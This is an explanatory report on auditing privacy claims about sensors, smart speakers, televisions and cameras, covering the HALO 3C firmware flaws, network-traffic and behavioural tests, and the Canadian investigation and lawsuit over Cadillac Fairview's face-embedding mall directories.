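A school administrator can check the sensor's software without any hacking, because its menus list the open-source and licensed software from other companies. A third-party speech library should appear in that list, but anything IPVideo Corporation wrote itself would not.

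### From a sensor to a bug

According to Notebookcheck, the two researchers found no sign that the microphones did anything beyond what the manufacturer had described. But they found that an attacker could get past the login by repeated guessing and replace the firmware with an altered version. They took control of their own unit and showed that it could serve as a listening device.

Motorola Solutions responded before the talk by publishing its *Security Advisory* (2025) on 4 August. The company called the flaws critical and told customers to install firmware version 2.17.0.2. The flaws affected every 3C running version 2.15.0.13 or lower, as well as older models. The company wrote that it knew of no case of anyone exploiting them against a customer. It warned that an attacker could take control of a sensor but did not mention microphones or listening, so a head teacher reading the advisory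 might not have realised what that control would include.

The same web page has entries from September 2023 and January 2024 that read "No Security Vulnerabilities". The company later said the flaws affected all earlier versions, so those entries were almost certainly wrong, though the company may have meant only that it knew of none.

In *Critical Firmware Update for HALO 2/3 Devices* (2025), Motorola Solutions promised to update sensors connected to its cloud service before 8 August, except those of customers who had opted out of automatic updates. Administrators had to update sensors that weren't connected by hand. Anyone checking a school's sensors today would therefore want to know the firmware version of each one.

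### Which statement the sales claim denied

A claim that a sensor does not record audio is easy to confuse with several others, and the Halo evidence bears differently on each.

The device contains two microphones. Neither the launch report nor the manual denied this, but many people who read that a device for toilets does not record audio would assume that it could not pick up sound.

The HALO 3C analyses sound by default, and its maker advertised this. Sellers have been less consistent. Ford AV's *Avigilon HALO 3C Smart Sensor* denies that the sensor records audio and then mentions "acoustic analytics", which is fair. Answering the same question, Chicago Communications wrote that the sensor detects "sound-level spikes". A sensor that reacts to "Help Emergency" has to distinguish words, so that answer leaves out what parents would most want to know.

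The sales claim was that the sensor does not record, and the evidence supports this, though not conclusively. The abstract of the talk *Unmasking the Snitch Puck* (Reynaldo and nyx, 2025) describes "light reverse-engineering" aimed at finding security flaws. The researchers were not trying to prove that no recording function existed, and they could have missed a rarely used one. Still, they had strong reasons to publicise any secret recording they found. Pelco's *Halo Smart Sensors & Halo Cloud* (2025), a fact sheet from another Motorola Solutions brand dated a month after the talk, repeats that the sensors protect privacy "by not using audio or visual recording". On the evidence from the talk, that is true of a sensor running the maker's own firmware.

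The system could be made to record audio, at least before the August 2025 update. That is compatible with "does not record audio" but not with "designed to prohibit", since a design that prohibits recording would ordinarily be understood to make it impossible, or at least very difficult. The manual's wording may have been intended to mean only that the menus offer no way to record or listen, in which case it should have been written that way.

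The recording claim also does not rule out live listening. Campus Safety's 2022 launch report announced two-way audio, which a user could start from an app or, after speaking the emergency phrase, through the device itself. When used through the device, two-way audio sends sound from the room to a guard. According to the 2024 manual, there is no direct monitoring, and the manual's table of contents has no entry for two-way audio. IPVideo Corporation may have dropped the feature on the 3C or confined it to the app.

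A promise about what a device can never do is very hard to keep if the device has both a microphone and replaceable software, because a hacker who takes it over can listen through it. A defender of the Halo could say that this is true of phones too, and that nobody expects phone makers to promise otherwise. *Hackers Can Turn Some Amazon Echo Models Into Bugging Devices* (Meyer, 2017) describes an attack on older units of Amazon's smart speaker that let a security researcher stream sound from the microphone. That attack required physical access and a soldering iron, whereas the Halo's flaws included a login that could be guessed over a network. People also know that a smart speaker listens and can keep one out of the bathroom, but pupils can't choose the fittings in a school toilet and have little reason to suspect them.

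The sensor's normal output can be revealing even if nobody hears a recording. In Security Journal Americas' *A smart sensor solution to protect privacy areas*, Davis, a company representative, praised customers who put together "a storyline using the motion detection, audio and occupancy data". The audio data are presumably alerts and sound levels, but they could still help to show who was shouting in a toilet, and when, especially alongside footage from a corridor camera.

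### One unit, one version, one date

The researchers examined a second-hand unit. A previous owner might have changed it, and the units in a particular school might have different parts or newer firmware. To extend a finding to other units, an examiner needs to know that they are the same model and run the same software. The Halo displays its model, firmware version and build date on a menu page. This is enough to catch an accidental mismatch but not tampering, because altered firmware can display any version number. A safer check is to copy the firmware from both units and compare the hashes, which are short codes computed from a file that change if anything in the file does.

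Findings can also go out of date within days. The August 2025 update fixed the security flaws but also added support for an occupancy sensor and another company's emergency software. The licence terms in IPVideo Corporation's manual say the software may install updates automatically without further notice. Once a sensor has version 2.17.0.2, its owner can't go back to an earlier one, so an examiner who wants to repeat the original work needs a unit that has missed the update.

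Encryption is another obstacle. Reynaldo and nyx announced in their abstract that they would release scripts for decrypting the maker's firmware, along with a copy of the device's files, so that others could check their work. They could do this partly because the device was poorly protected. Avigilon (2026) advertises that its successor, the Halo 4, has secure boot, which stops a device from starting software that the maker has not approved. This should make it much harder to turn the sensor into a bug, but if the maker also encrypts the storage, outsiders will find it harder to learn what the approved software does with sound. The Halo 4 also has more to examine, since Avigilon promotes it for "privacy-sensitive locations" and says it can detect screams and gunshots and provide two-way communication.

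A teardown also cannot detect face matching or transcription that happens on a server. The examiner can search the firmware for the addresses a device contacts and for code that sends sound or pictures, and infer what the server might receive, but not what the server does with it. Some devices also download models after installation, so a model missing from the factory firmware may be added later.

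The law limits who can do this work and on which devices. US copyright law forbids breaking the digital locks on software, but exempts good-faith security research on devices that the researcher has acquired lawfully or has the owner's permission to test. The Librarian of Congress reconsiders this exemption every three years. A student who opened a sensor on a school ceiling, or broke into one over the school network, could face criminal charges regardless of what the sensor contained. Buying a unit on eBay avoided that problem. Licence terms may also forbid reverse engineering, and IPVideo Corporation warns that unauthorised changes to the equipment invalidate its regulatory approvals.

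An institution that owns the devices can remove most of these difficulties by letting an examiner choose one from the ceiling and putting a spare in its place. This is better than giving the examiner a new unit from the supplier, which may not match those already in use.

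## Measuring network traffic and testing behaviour

Taking a device apart shows what it could do with sound or faces. To learn what it does in use, a checker can record the data it sends over the network, or expose it to sounds and people and watch how it responds. Neither method depends on the supplier. Recording the traffic requires the network operator's consent, because many countries make it a crime to intercept other people's communications.

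### Capturing the traffic

A device on a network sends data in packets, each carrying a destination address and a piece of the content. The checker copies the packets at a point that all of them pass through. For example, they can set the switch, the box that joins the network's cables, to send a copy of the device's traffic to a laptop running a recording program such as Wireshark. For the product-testing site RTINGS, Côté (2026) used this setup in *Testing Smart TV Tracking* on ten televisions, four streaming devices and a monitor.

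Another way is to connect the device by Wi-Fi through a computer that records all the traffic it passes on. Anselmi, Callejo and colleagues (2024), in *Watching TV with the Second-Party*, did this with Samsung and LG televisions. They started each recording before the television had power, because a device looks up the names of most of the servers it will contact within seconds of starting. A recording that begins later may show only the servers' numerical addresses.

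Most devices encrypt what they send, so the recording shows which servers a device contacted, when, and how much data it sent, but not the content. Timing and volume can still be revealing. *A Comprehensive Survey on Smart Home IoT Fingerprinting* (2025) lists the packet rate and the gaps between packets among the features analysts use, and encryption doesn't hide either. *Noisy Networks, Nosy Neighbors* (2025) used only encrypted Wi-Fi traffic to reconstruct a resident's evening, including the hour the games console came on and roughly when the person went to sleep.

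Some Wi-Fi traffic shows who made a device. A 2026 study with the same main title, *Noisy Networks, Nosy Neighbors*, identified the makers of most of the smart appliances in a flat from their hardware addresses, which begin with a code for the manufacturer. A checker with permission could use the same method to look for cameras or sensors missing from an official inventory, but it would miss equipment connected by cable, including many building cameras.

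A checker who controls the device can sometimes also read the content of its traffic. The usual method is to connect the device to the internet through a proxy, a computer that decrypts the traffic, copies it, encrypts it again and forwards it. This works only if the device accepts the proxy's certificate, a file that normally proves a server's identity. *AVP-Inspect* (2026), a study of apps on Apple's Vision Pro headset, used a certificate installed through the headset's settings. A ceiling sensor is unlikely to offer such a setting, and a well-built one rejects any certificate but its maker's. For *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020), Schönherr, Golla and colleagues instead took control of an old Amazon Echo's software and copied out its encryption keys, which takes much the same skills as extracting firmware. For most equipment in a school or a shop, the checker should expect to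 see only the destinations, times and volumes of the traffic.

Where traffic is captured also affects what a check can detect. Cameras often send video to a recorder in the same building, so monitoring only the building's internet connection will miss that stream, and monitoring only the camera's local network connection will miss whatever the recorder sends on. Traffic sent over a device's own mobile data connection would bypass both points.

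### How much data sound, text and faces take up

If the content is unreadable, its size is the next best clue. The sizes differ enormously depending on what the device sends.

| What the device sends | Working | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous sound, compressed to 16 kbit/s | 2,000 bytes × 86,400 seconds | About 173 MB a day |
| Eight hours of speech as compressed sound | 2,000 bytes × 28,800 seconds | About 58 MB |
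| The same eight hours as text | 480 minutes × 150 words × 6 characters | About 0.4 MB |
| One face embedding | 128 numbers × 4 bytes | 512 bytes |
| Embeddings of 2,000 passers-by | 2,000 × 512 bytes | About 1 MB |
| Five million embeddings | 5,000,000 × 512 bytes | About 2.6 GB |

Continuous sound, at 173 MB a day, should stand out in the traffic of a sensor that only reports air quality and the occasional alert. A transcript would not, because it is less than a hundredth of the size of the same speech as sound, and compression could make it smaller still. Anselmi and colleagues measured about 265 KB an hour between an LG television and one company's servers while the set sat on its home screen. That is over 6 MB a day, or about 15 times the size of a transcript of eight hours of speech.

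Embeddings are just as easy to miss in network traffic. Five million of them, roughly the number that a Canadian shopping-centre company's mall directories produced, would fit on a cheap memory stick and would add about 7 MB a day if sent evenly over a year.

Cameras are harder to check than sensors because their video traffic masks everything else. A camera that streams at 4 Mbit/s sends about 43 GB a day, and sound at 16 kbit/s would add 0.4 per cent to that, far less than the ordinary variation between a quiet day and a busy one. But sound from a camera usually travels in the same stream as the picture, so anyone with the camera's password can look for it by opening the stream in a video player that lists its tracks. If the list includes an audio track, a claim that the microphone is off is false.

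Volume can therefore reveal a sensor that streams sound, but it easily misses one that sends transcripts, or a camera that sends embeddings. The same problem arose in *Panoptispy* (Pan, Ren and colleagues, 2018), which tested whether Android apps secretly upload sound, pictures or video. The study examined the code of 17,260 apps, of which 43.8 per cent requested permission to use the microphone, and then ran the 9,100 that seemed most likely to leak. A program made up to 5,000 random taps and other inputs in each app, for 16 minutes at most, while a proxy decrypted the traffic. The researchers searched that traffic for the byte sequences that mark the start of common media files.

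"Panoptispy", a 2018 study of Android apps, found none that uploaded sound, but it found 21 cases of apps sending pictures or video and classed 12 of them as leaks. GoPuff, a delivery app, sent video of its own screen to an analytics company as soon as a user opened it.

Pan and colleagues tested whether their method could detect audio before relying on its failure to find any. They wrote an app that uploaded every type of file on their list, and they recovered all of them except raw audio, which has no distinctive opening bytes. They also tested apps known to handle sound. Two voice assistants, Hound and Robin, turned speech into text on the phone and uploaded only the text, which a search for audio files could not detect. The researchers did not examine what apps do in the background. Their result is good evidence that popular apps in 2017 were not routinely uploading recordings during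 use, but it provides very little evidence about transcripts.

Later work on apps has some of the same limits. According to *Poor Privacy Practices Of The Apple App Store* (2026), large studies of app traffic typically run each app for a short time with no user interaction, which would miss anything that starts when somebody speaks. *AVP-Inspect* includes some sessions of an hour. It also compares each app's privacy policy and privacy label with the app's behaviour instead of accepting them as true, because the developer writes both.

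Some audits do not measure network traffic or test behaviour. De Clark, Bobkova and Shrestha (2026), in *Balancing Usability and Compliance in AI Smart Devices*, scored the settings screens and policies of Google Home, Alexa and Siri, and stated that they did not try to verify the safeguards inside. That is a reasonable way to study whether people can find the privacy settings, but a supplier's advertised "privacy audit" may cover no more than this, so the buyer should ask whether anybody recorded the traffic.

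### Comparing silence with speech

The simplest test of a sensor that supposedly ignores conversation is to compare its network traffic when the room is silent and when somebody is talking. Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, developed a careful version of this test for smart speakers, which listen for a wake word such as "Alexa" and then send what follows to the company's servers.

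The researchers first left the speakers alone for a week and recorded the background traffic. They then asked each speaker a short question at least 135 times and recorded the traffic again. All of the traffic was encrypted, and no server received only sound, so they had to tell the two situations apart by the amount of traffic. For each speaker, they set a threshold halfway between the highest peak in the background traffic and the lowest peak recorded for any question. They treated any later second of traffic above the threshold as a sign that the speaker was sending sound.

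| Speaker | Highest background peak (KB/s) | Lowest peak when woken (KB/s) | Threshold (KB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Echo Dot | 8.9 | 15.5 | 12.2 |
| Harman Kardon Invoke | 9.7 | 17.4 | 13.6 |
| Google Home Mini | 41.7 | 50.5 | 46.1 |
| Apple HomePod | 145.9 | 6.9 | 76.4 |

The method worked well on the Google speaker, where the traffic agreed every time with a camera pointed at the speaker's light. Agreement was about 95 to 98 per cent on the Echo Dots and 81 per cent on the Invoke. The method failed on the HomePod because the background traffic had a peak 21 times higher than the quietest upload, so the traffic showed almost no agreement with the light. Without the week of background recording, a checker might have mistaken those peaks for eavesdropping, or taken the lack of a clear signal as proof that there was none.

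A threshold like this detects bursts of traffic, but it could miss a hidden microphone that sends audio at a low, steady rate. Audio sent at 2 KB/s would never cross the Echo Dot's threshold of 12.2 KB/s, but it would add 173 MB of traffic a day. The checker therefore has to compare daily totals as well as peaks.

Someone testing a corridor or toilet sensor could adapt this method by playing recorded speech through a loudspeaker, which avoids exposing real conversations. They would compare the sensor's traffic during speech with its traffic during silence and during speech-free noise of the same loudness. Without the noise, the comparison is hard to interpret, because a sensor that only measures loudness will also send more data when a room gets louder. Devices that listen for speech can respond very differently to speech and noise. Schönherr and colleagues played about six hours of environmental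 noise to 11 smart speakers and activated none of them, while English television, news and other speech recordings activated ten.

The checker should alternate between speech and silence in random order. Suppose they measure network traffic this way for five hours of each, and every hour of speech produces more traffic than every hour of silence. If speech made no difference, there would be a 1 in 252 chance of this result. If all the speech came in the afternoon, an afternoon software update could produce the same pattern.

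The checker should also make the device send something, such as an alert triggered by its emergency phrase, to confirm that the recording picks it up. Pan and colleagues used a test app for the same purpose.

The network traffic recording has to continue after the test speech stops, because a device with storage can hold sound or text and send it hours later. Another day of recording is a sensible minimum, though it can't rule out a device that waits longer.

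### What the speaker studies found

Dubois and colleagues used this set-up to measure how often speakers activate by mistake. They played 134 hours of dialogue from 12 television series to seven speakers, twice in the United States and twice in Britain. The highest rate was 0.95 false activations an hour. Most were short, but on some speakers one in ten lasted at least ten seconds, which is long enough to capture a sentence or two of a private conversation.

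Most of the mistakes did not recur reliably when the researchers played the same passage again. On every speaker, the most common kind of false activation appeared in fewer than a quarter of the rounds. If a passage wakes a speaker one time in four, a test that plays it twice will miss the problem 56 per cent of the time, and a test that plays it ten times will miss it about 6 per cent of the time.

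Both 2020 studies also compared what the speakers sent with what they showed their users. Schönherr and colleagues opened up the Echo and found that it scored each sound between 0 and 1 for its resemblance to the wake word. In normal use, a score above 0.57 turned on the light and started an upload. A score between 0.1 and 0.57 counted as a near miss, and the Echo uploaded nothing. Traffic from the other speakers suggested that they too sent sound only while the light was on, except for one made by Xiaomi, which seemed to upload near misses with its light off. The evidence about the Xiaomi speaker is weaker than the evidence about the Echo because the researchers inferred it from traffic alone, but a test that relied on the light would have missed any such uploads.

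Dubois and colleagues found a smaller discrepancy in the companies' own records. On four occasions, a speaker lit up but the activation did not appear in the history that the company shows its customers, and in three of these the network traffic suggested that the speaker had sent audio. Four cases is a small number for the 268 hours of dialogue played in the American tests, but a company under test has an interest in what its log shows, and here the researchers could compare the log with a second source.

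The figures describe software from 2019 and 2020 and are probably out of date for any speaker on sale now. *Covert Surveillance in Smart Devices* (Shouli, Bobkova and Shrestha, 2025), a review of 171 papers, still lists accidental waking as a problem but includes no new measurements. Some of the researchers who produced the figures have since studied what companies do with the sound that speakers send. *Echoes of Privacy* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is a study of whether voice assistants build profiles of their users. According to Northeastern University, where several of the researchers work, the team had to trick the assistants into profiling them, and the results varied greatly between Alexa, Siri and Google Assistant. Measuring traffic could not have detected this profiling, because it happens on servers after the sound arrives.

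### Turning a function off and on

Many claims are of the form "the function exists, but we have disabled it". A checker can test such a claim by recording the traffic with the function on, turning it off, and recording again. The best examples come from smart televisions, which often have a feature called automatic content recognition. The set takes frequent snapshots of the screen and computes a short fingerprint from them. The maker's server compares this with a library of known programmes, and the results help to target advertising. The process resembles face identification in that the fingerprint is enough to recognise the picture, even though the picture never leaves the device.

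Anselmi and colleagues tested one Samsung and one LG television in each of two countries, Britain and the United States. They ran each for an hour in six situations, including an aerial broadcast, a Netflix or YouTube stream, and a laptop or games console connected by cable. They repeated the tests with the user logged in and logged out, and with tracking allowed and refused. They looked for servers with "acr" (automatic content recognition) in their names, without decrypting the traffic.

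In Britain, the LG set exchanged about 4,760 KB with its recognition server during an hour of broadcast television, against 265 KB when idle and 264 KB when streaming. With a laptop or console attached, it exchanged about 4,300 KB, so the recognition feature was working even when the television served only as a screen. The LG set sent data every 15 seconds and the Samsung about once a minute. The server that probably received the Samsung's fingerprints handled only about 441 KB in an hour of broadcast television, which is about the size of eight hours of speech as text.

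When the researchers opted out of tracking, all traffic to those servers stopped, in both countries and on both brands. This is stronger evidence than a company's assurance that the setting works, but the search would have missed a fingerprint sent to a server whose name did not suggest tracking. The researchers looked for new servers related to the feature after opting out and found none, but they warned that searching by name might not work for other manufacturers.

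Côté's tests, updated in July 2026, show that the warning was justified. On Samsung, Sony and LG sets, turning the feature off stopped the identifiable traffic or changed it dramatically. On a TCL set, turning it off made no clear difference to the volume of traffic or the names of the servers. TCL may be sending viewing data to the same servers as updates and diagnostics, so the test could not show whether the off switch works.

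Most cameras probably send alerts, software updates and face data to a single cloud address, so a checker can't isolate the face data. Comparing traffic with face matching on and off is informative only if turning it on visibly changes the traffic. If the traffic looks the same, the test can't detect face matching. A checker should therefore ask the institution to switch the disputed function on briefly in a test room, with consenting volunteers, and see whether the traffic changes.

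Country and content also affect the result. Anselmi and colleagues saw heavy recognition traffic on the makers' own free streaming channels in the United States but not in Britain. UC Davis' *Your Smart TV is Watching What You Watch*, a news article about the study, gives different agreements with programme owners as the probable explanation. A clean result from a supplier's home market may not hold for the same model elsewhere.

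The two studies disagree about whether the sets fingerprint Netflix. Anselmi and colleagues concluded that they do not, because the bursts of traffic were up to 12 times smaller than during broadcasts. Côté saw regular bursts from an LG set during Netflix and counted them as collection. The sets may have changed between the studies, or Côté's bursts may be the same small ones that Anselmi and colleagues discounted. Neither study can resolve the disagreement, because somebody would have to read the content of the bursts.

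### Comparing an empty room with faces

The same approach can test whether a camera reacts to faces, but an empty room is a poor comparison on its own. Video compression stores mainly what changes from one frame to the next, so any movement increases the traffic, whether from a person or a curtain. A fairer test compares the traffic from an empty room, from volunteers walking through with their backs to the camera or their faces covered, and from the same volunteers walking through facing it.

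If the traffic rises by about the same amount in both walks, the camera is probably responding to movement. If it rises consistently more when faces are visible, something in the system is processing faces. The size of the increase roughly indicates what is being sent. A box around a face takes a few dozen bytes, an embedding about 512, and a cropped picture of the face several thousand, but the software may bundle several items together or wrap them in other data. If all the matching happens on a server that already receives the full video, the camera's traffic will be the same in both walks.

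### Repeat visits

It is hard to tell from network traffic whether a system recognises people, so testing the system's output is often better. Shops and shopping centres commonly use systems that count visitors, and some of these systems report how many visitors are new and how many are returning. A system can do this only if it has some way to tell that the same person made two visits.

If ten volunteers each walk past the camera four times in a day, a system that only counts people should report about 40 visitors, while one that matches faces perfectly should report 10. Real systems miss some people and confuse others, so the checker also needs a comparison with 40 different people who each pass once. If the system reports 38 visitors for that group and 13 for the ten volunteers, it is recognising people.

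The system may be matching visitors' clothing, as appearance search does, or signals from their phones, rather than their faces. To find out which, the checker has everyone leave their phones outside and changes one thing at a time.

| Arrangement | Result that would suggest matching | What the system probably uses |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, new clothes each time, face visible | One visitor | The face, or possibly build or gait |
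| Same person, same clothes, face covered | One visitor | Clothing or build |
| Different people in identical coats and hats, faces visible | One visitor | Clothing |
| Different people, identical coats and hats, faces covered | One visitor | Clothing |

The first arrangement tests a claim of no facial recognition most directly. If the system links the visits, the checker repeats the test with faces covered and different clothes on each visit. If the system no longer links the visits, it very likely used faces to link the earlier ones.

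A system may keep embeddings for an hour to avoid counting a shopper twice and then delete them, so the checker should repeat the visits after an hour, a day and a week. If the system links visits a week apart, it stores something about each face for at least that long, which the operator's retention policy ought to mention.

Testing a system by counting volunteers' repeat visits requires access to its visitor reports, which outsiders seldom have. The test can also detect only what appears in those reports. If the system reports ten volunteers as 40 visitors, it may still be storing embeddings that have not yet been compared.

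### What no detections can show

If a checker plays 100 different recorded conversations near a sensor and sees no sign of an upload after any of them, the sensor may never upload conversations, or it may upload them occasionally but not have uploaded any of these 100. A short calculation can separate these cases.

If the sensor uploads each conversation with probability p, the chance that it uploads none of 100 is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting that to 5 per cent gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 0.03. If a test of 100 conversations finds no uploads, the true rate is therefore below about 3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The test cannot distinguish 2 per cent from zero, and at 2 per cent a sensor that picks up 1,000 conversations a week would upload 20 of them.

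Dividing three by the number of clean trials gives a quick estimate of the limit. The limit falls to 1 per cent after about 300 such trials and to 0.1 per cent after about 3,000, but it never reaches zero.

The same arithmetic applies to test length. At the highest rate that Dubois and colleagues measured, 0.95 false activations an hour, a smart speaker would have none in about 39 per cent of one-hour tests. A checker needs a little over three hours of speech to have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one, and more than 30 hours if the device activates a tenth as often.

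The 3 per cent figure assumes that each trial would have detected any upload. If the recording catches only half of all uploads, the limit doubles to about 6 per cent. If the device sends transcripts that can't be distinguished from its background traffic, the limit is meaningless, because the test would detect nothing however often the device uploaded.

It also assumes that the trials are independent, which they usually aren't in a quick test. One recording played 100 times in an afternoon tests one voice, one volume and one state of the software. If the sensor reacts only to a phrase that isn't in the recording, or only at night, all 100 trials will miss the reaction. The trials should use different speakers, words, times of day, distances and devices.

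Some software behaves differently when it detects a test, so Pan and colleagues ran their apps on real phones rather than simulated ones. A camera would be less able to detect a test, but its operators would know more easily and could turn a function off beforehand if they knew the date. Unannounced tests make this harder. The count of clean trials has to restart after each firmware update, because the new version may behave differently even if the old one passed 100 trials.

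## Two investigations with access to the systems

Tests from outside a system can easily miss face embeddings and transcripts, because sending them uses little network traffic. Investigators who can read the system's files do not have that problem. When Canadian privacy regulators investigated the Cadillac Fairview shopping malls, they visited the companies involved and copied a database. When Ontario's regulator investigated snack machines at the University of Waterloo, it had only written answers and technical manuals, but these were enough to refute part of what the suppliers had written.

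### The screen at Chinook Centre

Cadillac Fairview owns and runs shopping malls across Canada. Many have digital directories, which are touch-screen maps of the mall. A company called Mappedin supplied the software. In July 2018 somebody photographed a directory screen at the Chinook Centre mall in Calgary that was displaying programming terms, including "FaceEncoder" and "FaceAnalyzer", and posted the picture on Reddit. News outlets then reported that the malls were using facial recognition.

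Canada's federal privacy commissioner opened an investigation within days. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's announcement, *Privacy Commissioner launches investigation into Cadillac Fairview* (2018), recorded the company's position at the time, that it was not capturing images of individuals. The commissioners of Alberta and British Columbia joined the federal office, and the three published their findings in *Joint investigation of The Cadillac Fairview Corporation Limited* (2020).

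The directories had cameras behind the glass at the edge of the screen, where visitors would not easily notice them. Mappedin installed the analysis software as a test in June 2017 and removed it that December. It then ran the software in 12 malls from 31 May 2018, on about 60 per cent of the directories.

A checker could have learned little about this from the paperwork. The two companies' contract mentioned webcams but not the analysis software. Stickers on the mall doors said that video recording was for safety and security. The company's privacy policy mentioned cameras that might help predict "demographic information" about visitors, but only about 2,300 words into a 5,000-word document. A reader who found that sentence would have had good reason to ask questions, but still could not have known what the software kept.

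### What Cadillac Fairview told the regulators

Cadillac Fairview described the product as "facial detection software". By its account, the software checked whether a face was in view and estimated the person's gender and age range, which amounts to face detection and facial analysis. The company wrote that all processing happened locally and in real time, and that the software made no pictures or video except during testing. It also wrote that the software never compared faces with a database of known people, and that "[n]o information other than the anonymous output data is retained". It maintained throughout that the software had no facial recognition capabilities.

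To support this account, the company commissioned a report from an associate professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel who works on computer vision and biometrics. Its lawyers gave the professor a "snapshot" containing parts of the program code, two official notices about the investigation, and Cadillac Fairview's letter answering the regulators' questions. The professor concluded that the software did not report personal information, and that nobody could trace the stored age and gender estimates back to a customer.

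That conclusion was probably correct about the age and gender estimates. But the professor had only part of the code and did not have the supplier's database, so he or she could not see what else the system had stored. One of the four documents was the company's own account of how the software worked, which the report was supposed to check independently. The commissioners later described the method as limited for this reason.

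The professor's report, which Cadillac Fairview had submitted, also contradicted the company's claim that the software had no facial recognition capabilities. It listed the software's steps as face detection, face encoding and face tracking, and it named FaceNet, a program that compares faces by their embeddings.

### What the investigators copied

The investigators did not rely on the professor's report. They had already visited Cadillac Fairview's headquarters in Toronto, interviewed staff, watched a directory in operation, and copied records from it for their technology analysts.

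In its written answers, Cadillac Fairview had named one program, Rude Carnie, which is open-source software for detecting faces and estimating age and gender. This was true but incomplete. The copied records showed that the directories also used FaceNet, the program most relevant to a claim about facial recognition.

From the records, the analysts worked out what a directory did each time somebody stood in front of it:

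1. It found a face, drew a box around it and held the picture inside the box in memory.
2. It gave the face a random number, so that it could tell apart several people in view at once.
3. It converted the picture into an embedding.
4. It estimated the probability that the face belonged to each of eight age groups, and that it was male or female.
5. It overwrote the picture. The whole process took milliseconds.
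6. It sent the results to Mappedin's servers.

Cadillac Fairview was right that the picture was deleted, but wrong about the results. Besides the age and gender estimates, each record contained the embedding, the random number, codes for the directory and the camera, the name of the mall, and the time.

Mappedin correctly argued that the random numbers identified nobody, since a person who walked away and came back would receive a new one. But anyone with the database could at least try to use the embeddings stored beside the numbers to link a morning visit with an afternoon one, or a visit in Calgary with one in Toronto.

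The investigators next visited Mappedin's offices and obtained a copy of the whole database, which held 5,061,324 embeddings. If they all date from the pilot, the 12 malls together were adding about 78,000 a day. The number of shoppers is unknown but was probably far lower than five million, since someone who lingers at a map can produce several embeddings.

Nobody could explain why the database existed. Mappedin told the investigators that the programmer responsible had left the company. Cadillac Fairview said it had not known about the database, according to the regulators' news release, *Cadillac Fairview collected 5 million shoppers' images* (Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia, 2020). This is plausible, because neither company seems to have used the embeddings for anything, and a programmer could easily have saved every field by default. If so, Cadillac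 Fairview's denial was sincere, and it was wrong because nobody had looked at the data first.

The database was on a server that Mappedin had decommissioned. The investigators found that the server was easy to restart and that everything on it was still readable. A supplier that says it has "decommissioned" a system may therefore not have deleted anything, so a checker should also ask for evidence of deletion.

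### Sound in three of the sixteen test videos

Cadillac Fairview told the regulators about a calibration exercise held before the launch. On three days in April and May 2018, cameras at the Toronto Eaton Centre and Sherway Gardens in Ontario recorded sixteen one-hour videos, which Mappedin kept. The investigators analysed the files and found that three had sound.

The original complaint was about faces, and nothing on the screen in Calgary indicated audio, so the investigators found the sound only because they had the files. Only three of the sixteen videos had sound, which suggests that somebody had left a setting on by mistake, though the commissioners did not establish how it happened. Checking four videos at random would have missed the sound 39 per cent of the time, so the investigators had to go through all of them to be sure of finding it.

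### Which denials the files refuted

The commissioners' evidence contradicted some of the company's statements and supported others.

| Cadillac Fairview's claim | Evidence from the investigation | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The software had no facial recognition capabilities | It included FaceNet, which computes embeddings for matching | False as a claim about capability |
| Only anonymous output was kept | Mappedin's database held 5,061,324 embeddings with times and places | False |
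| The software made no images outside testing | It held a picture of each face in memory for milliseconds | True only if a picture has to last to count |
| Nobody compared the faces with known people | No evidence that either company had tried to identify anyone | Consistent with the evidence |
| The software was off from 31 July 2018 | Records on the server had times as late as 3 August | Doubtful by a few days |

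The late records could have an innocent cause, such as a directory with the wrong date or one that Mappedin switched off late.

Nobody found evidence that the software was used to identify people, so some of the publicity was misleading. The news release's headline refers to "5 million shoppers' images", but the company had kept embeddings rather than images, and the commissioners did not know how many shoppers they came from. The release also calls the software "facial recognition technology", which is a fair description of FaceNet, but many readers would have assumed that the malls were identifying people.

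Cadillac Fairview disagreed with the findings. It continued to argue that it had collected no personal information because there could be none without an identifiable person. It did remove the software and delete the embeddings and videos it did not need for legal purposes. The commissioners asked it to promise to obtain shoppers' express consent if it ever used the technology again. It refused, calling the request speculative, and instead offered "adequate consent" under the law.

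### Why the findings did not count as proof in court

The regulators' findings were much less useful to shoppers who sued. Joshua Cleaver and Curtis Kieres asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to let them represent everybody who had looked at a directory in the 12 malls. In *Cleaver v. The Cadillac Fairview Corporation Limited* (2025), Justice Forth refused to certify the case as a class action.

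To obtain certification, the plaintiffs had to show "some basis in fact" for most of the legal requirements. This standard is much lower than the one for proving the case, but it requires admissible evidence. The plaintiffs offered the commissioners' report. The judge accepted it as background but not as proof of its contents, so she couldn't rely on it as evidence that Cadillac Fairview had collected images or biometric information without consent. She followed a Federal Court decision on similar reports about the Canadian police and Clearwater AI, a facial recognition company.

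Jason Frankovitz, a programmer and one of the plaintiffs' experts, wrote his first report from the commissioners' findings and the plaintiffs' own claim, without examining any code, logs or running system. The judge gave it little weight because relying on it would have meant accepting the commissioners' findings indirectly. John Wunderlich, a privacy specialist who was also an expert for the plaintiffs, had seen neither the software nor the data, so she disregarded his opinions on how the software worked. The remaining expert, Richard Zhang, a computer scientist at Simon Fraser University hired by Cadillac Fairview, had examined the stored data, part of which still existed because the companies had kept it for legal purposes.

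Zhang confirmed that the software included FaceNet and that each record contained a 128-number embedding. Unlike the commissioners, he thought the software performed face analysis and not facial recognition, because it did not compare anyone with a set of known faces. The commissioners had described the embeddings as unique representations built from a series of facial measurements. Zhang objected that FaceNet does not measure the distances between features such as the eyes and nose, and that two different people can have very similar embeddings. He is right on both points, as false matches show, but an embedding can be useful for matching faces without being unique.

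He also tested whether the data could identify the two plaintiffs by converting 35 photographs of them into embeddings and finding the closest record to each. For Cleaver, who used the directories at Pacific Centre in Vancouver, none of the 15 closest records came from British Columbia. For Kieres, who visited Chinook Centre between 9 and 12 July 2018, the closest records were from 13 and 21 July. Every match was therefore wrong, and Zhang had "close to zero confidence" that anyone could find themselves in the data.

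This is good evidence that a stranger's photograph would not reliably pick out one shopper from five million records, but weaker evidence that the data could never identify anyone. Only about 60 per cent of the directories ran the software, so one or both of the men may not have been in the database, in which case the closest record had to belong to somebody else. A fairer test would have searched for someone who was definitely in the data, such as a Mappedin employee who had stood in front of a directory at a known time. If that search had also failed, Zhang's conclusion would be much stronger.

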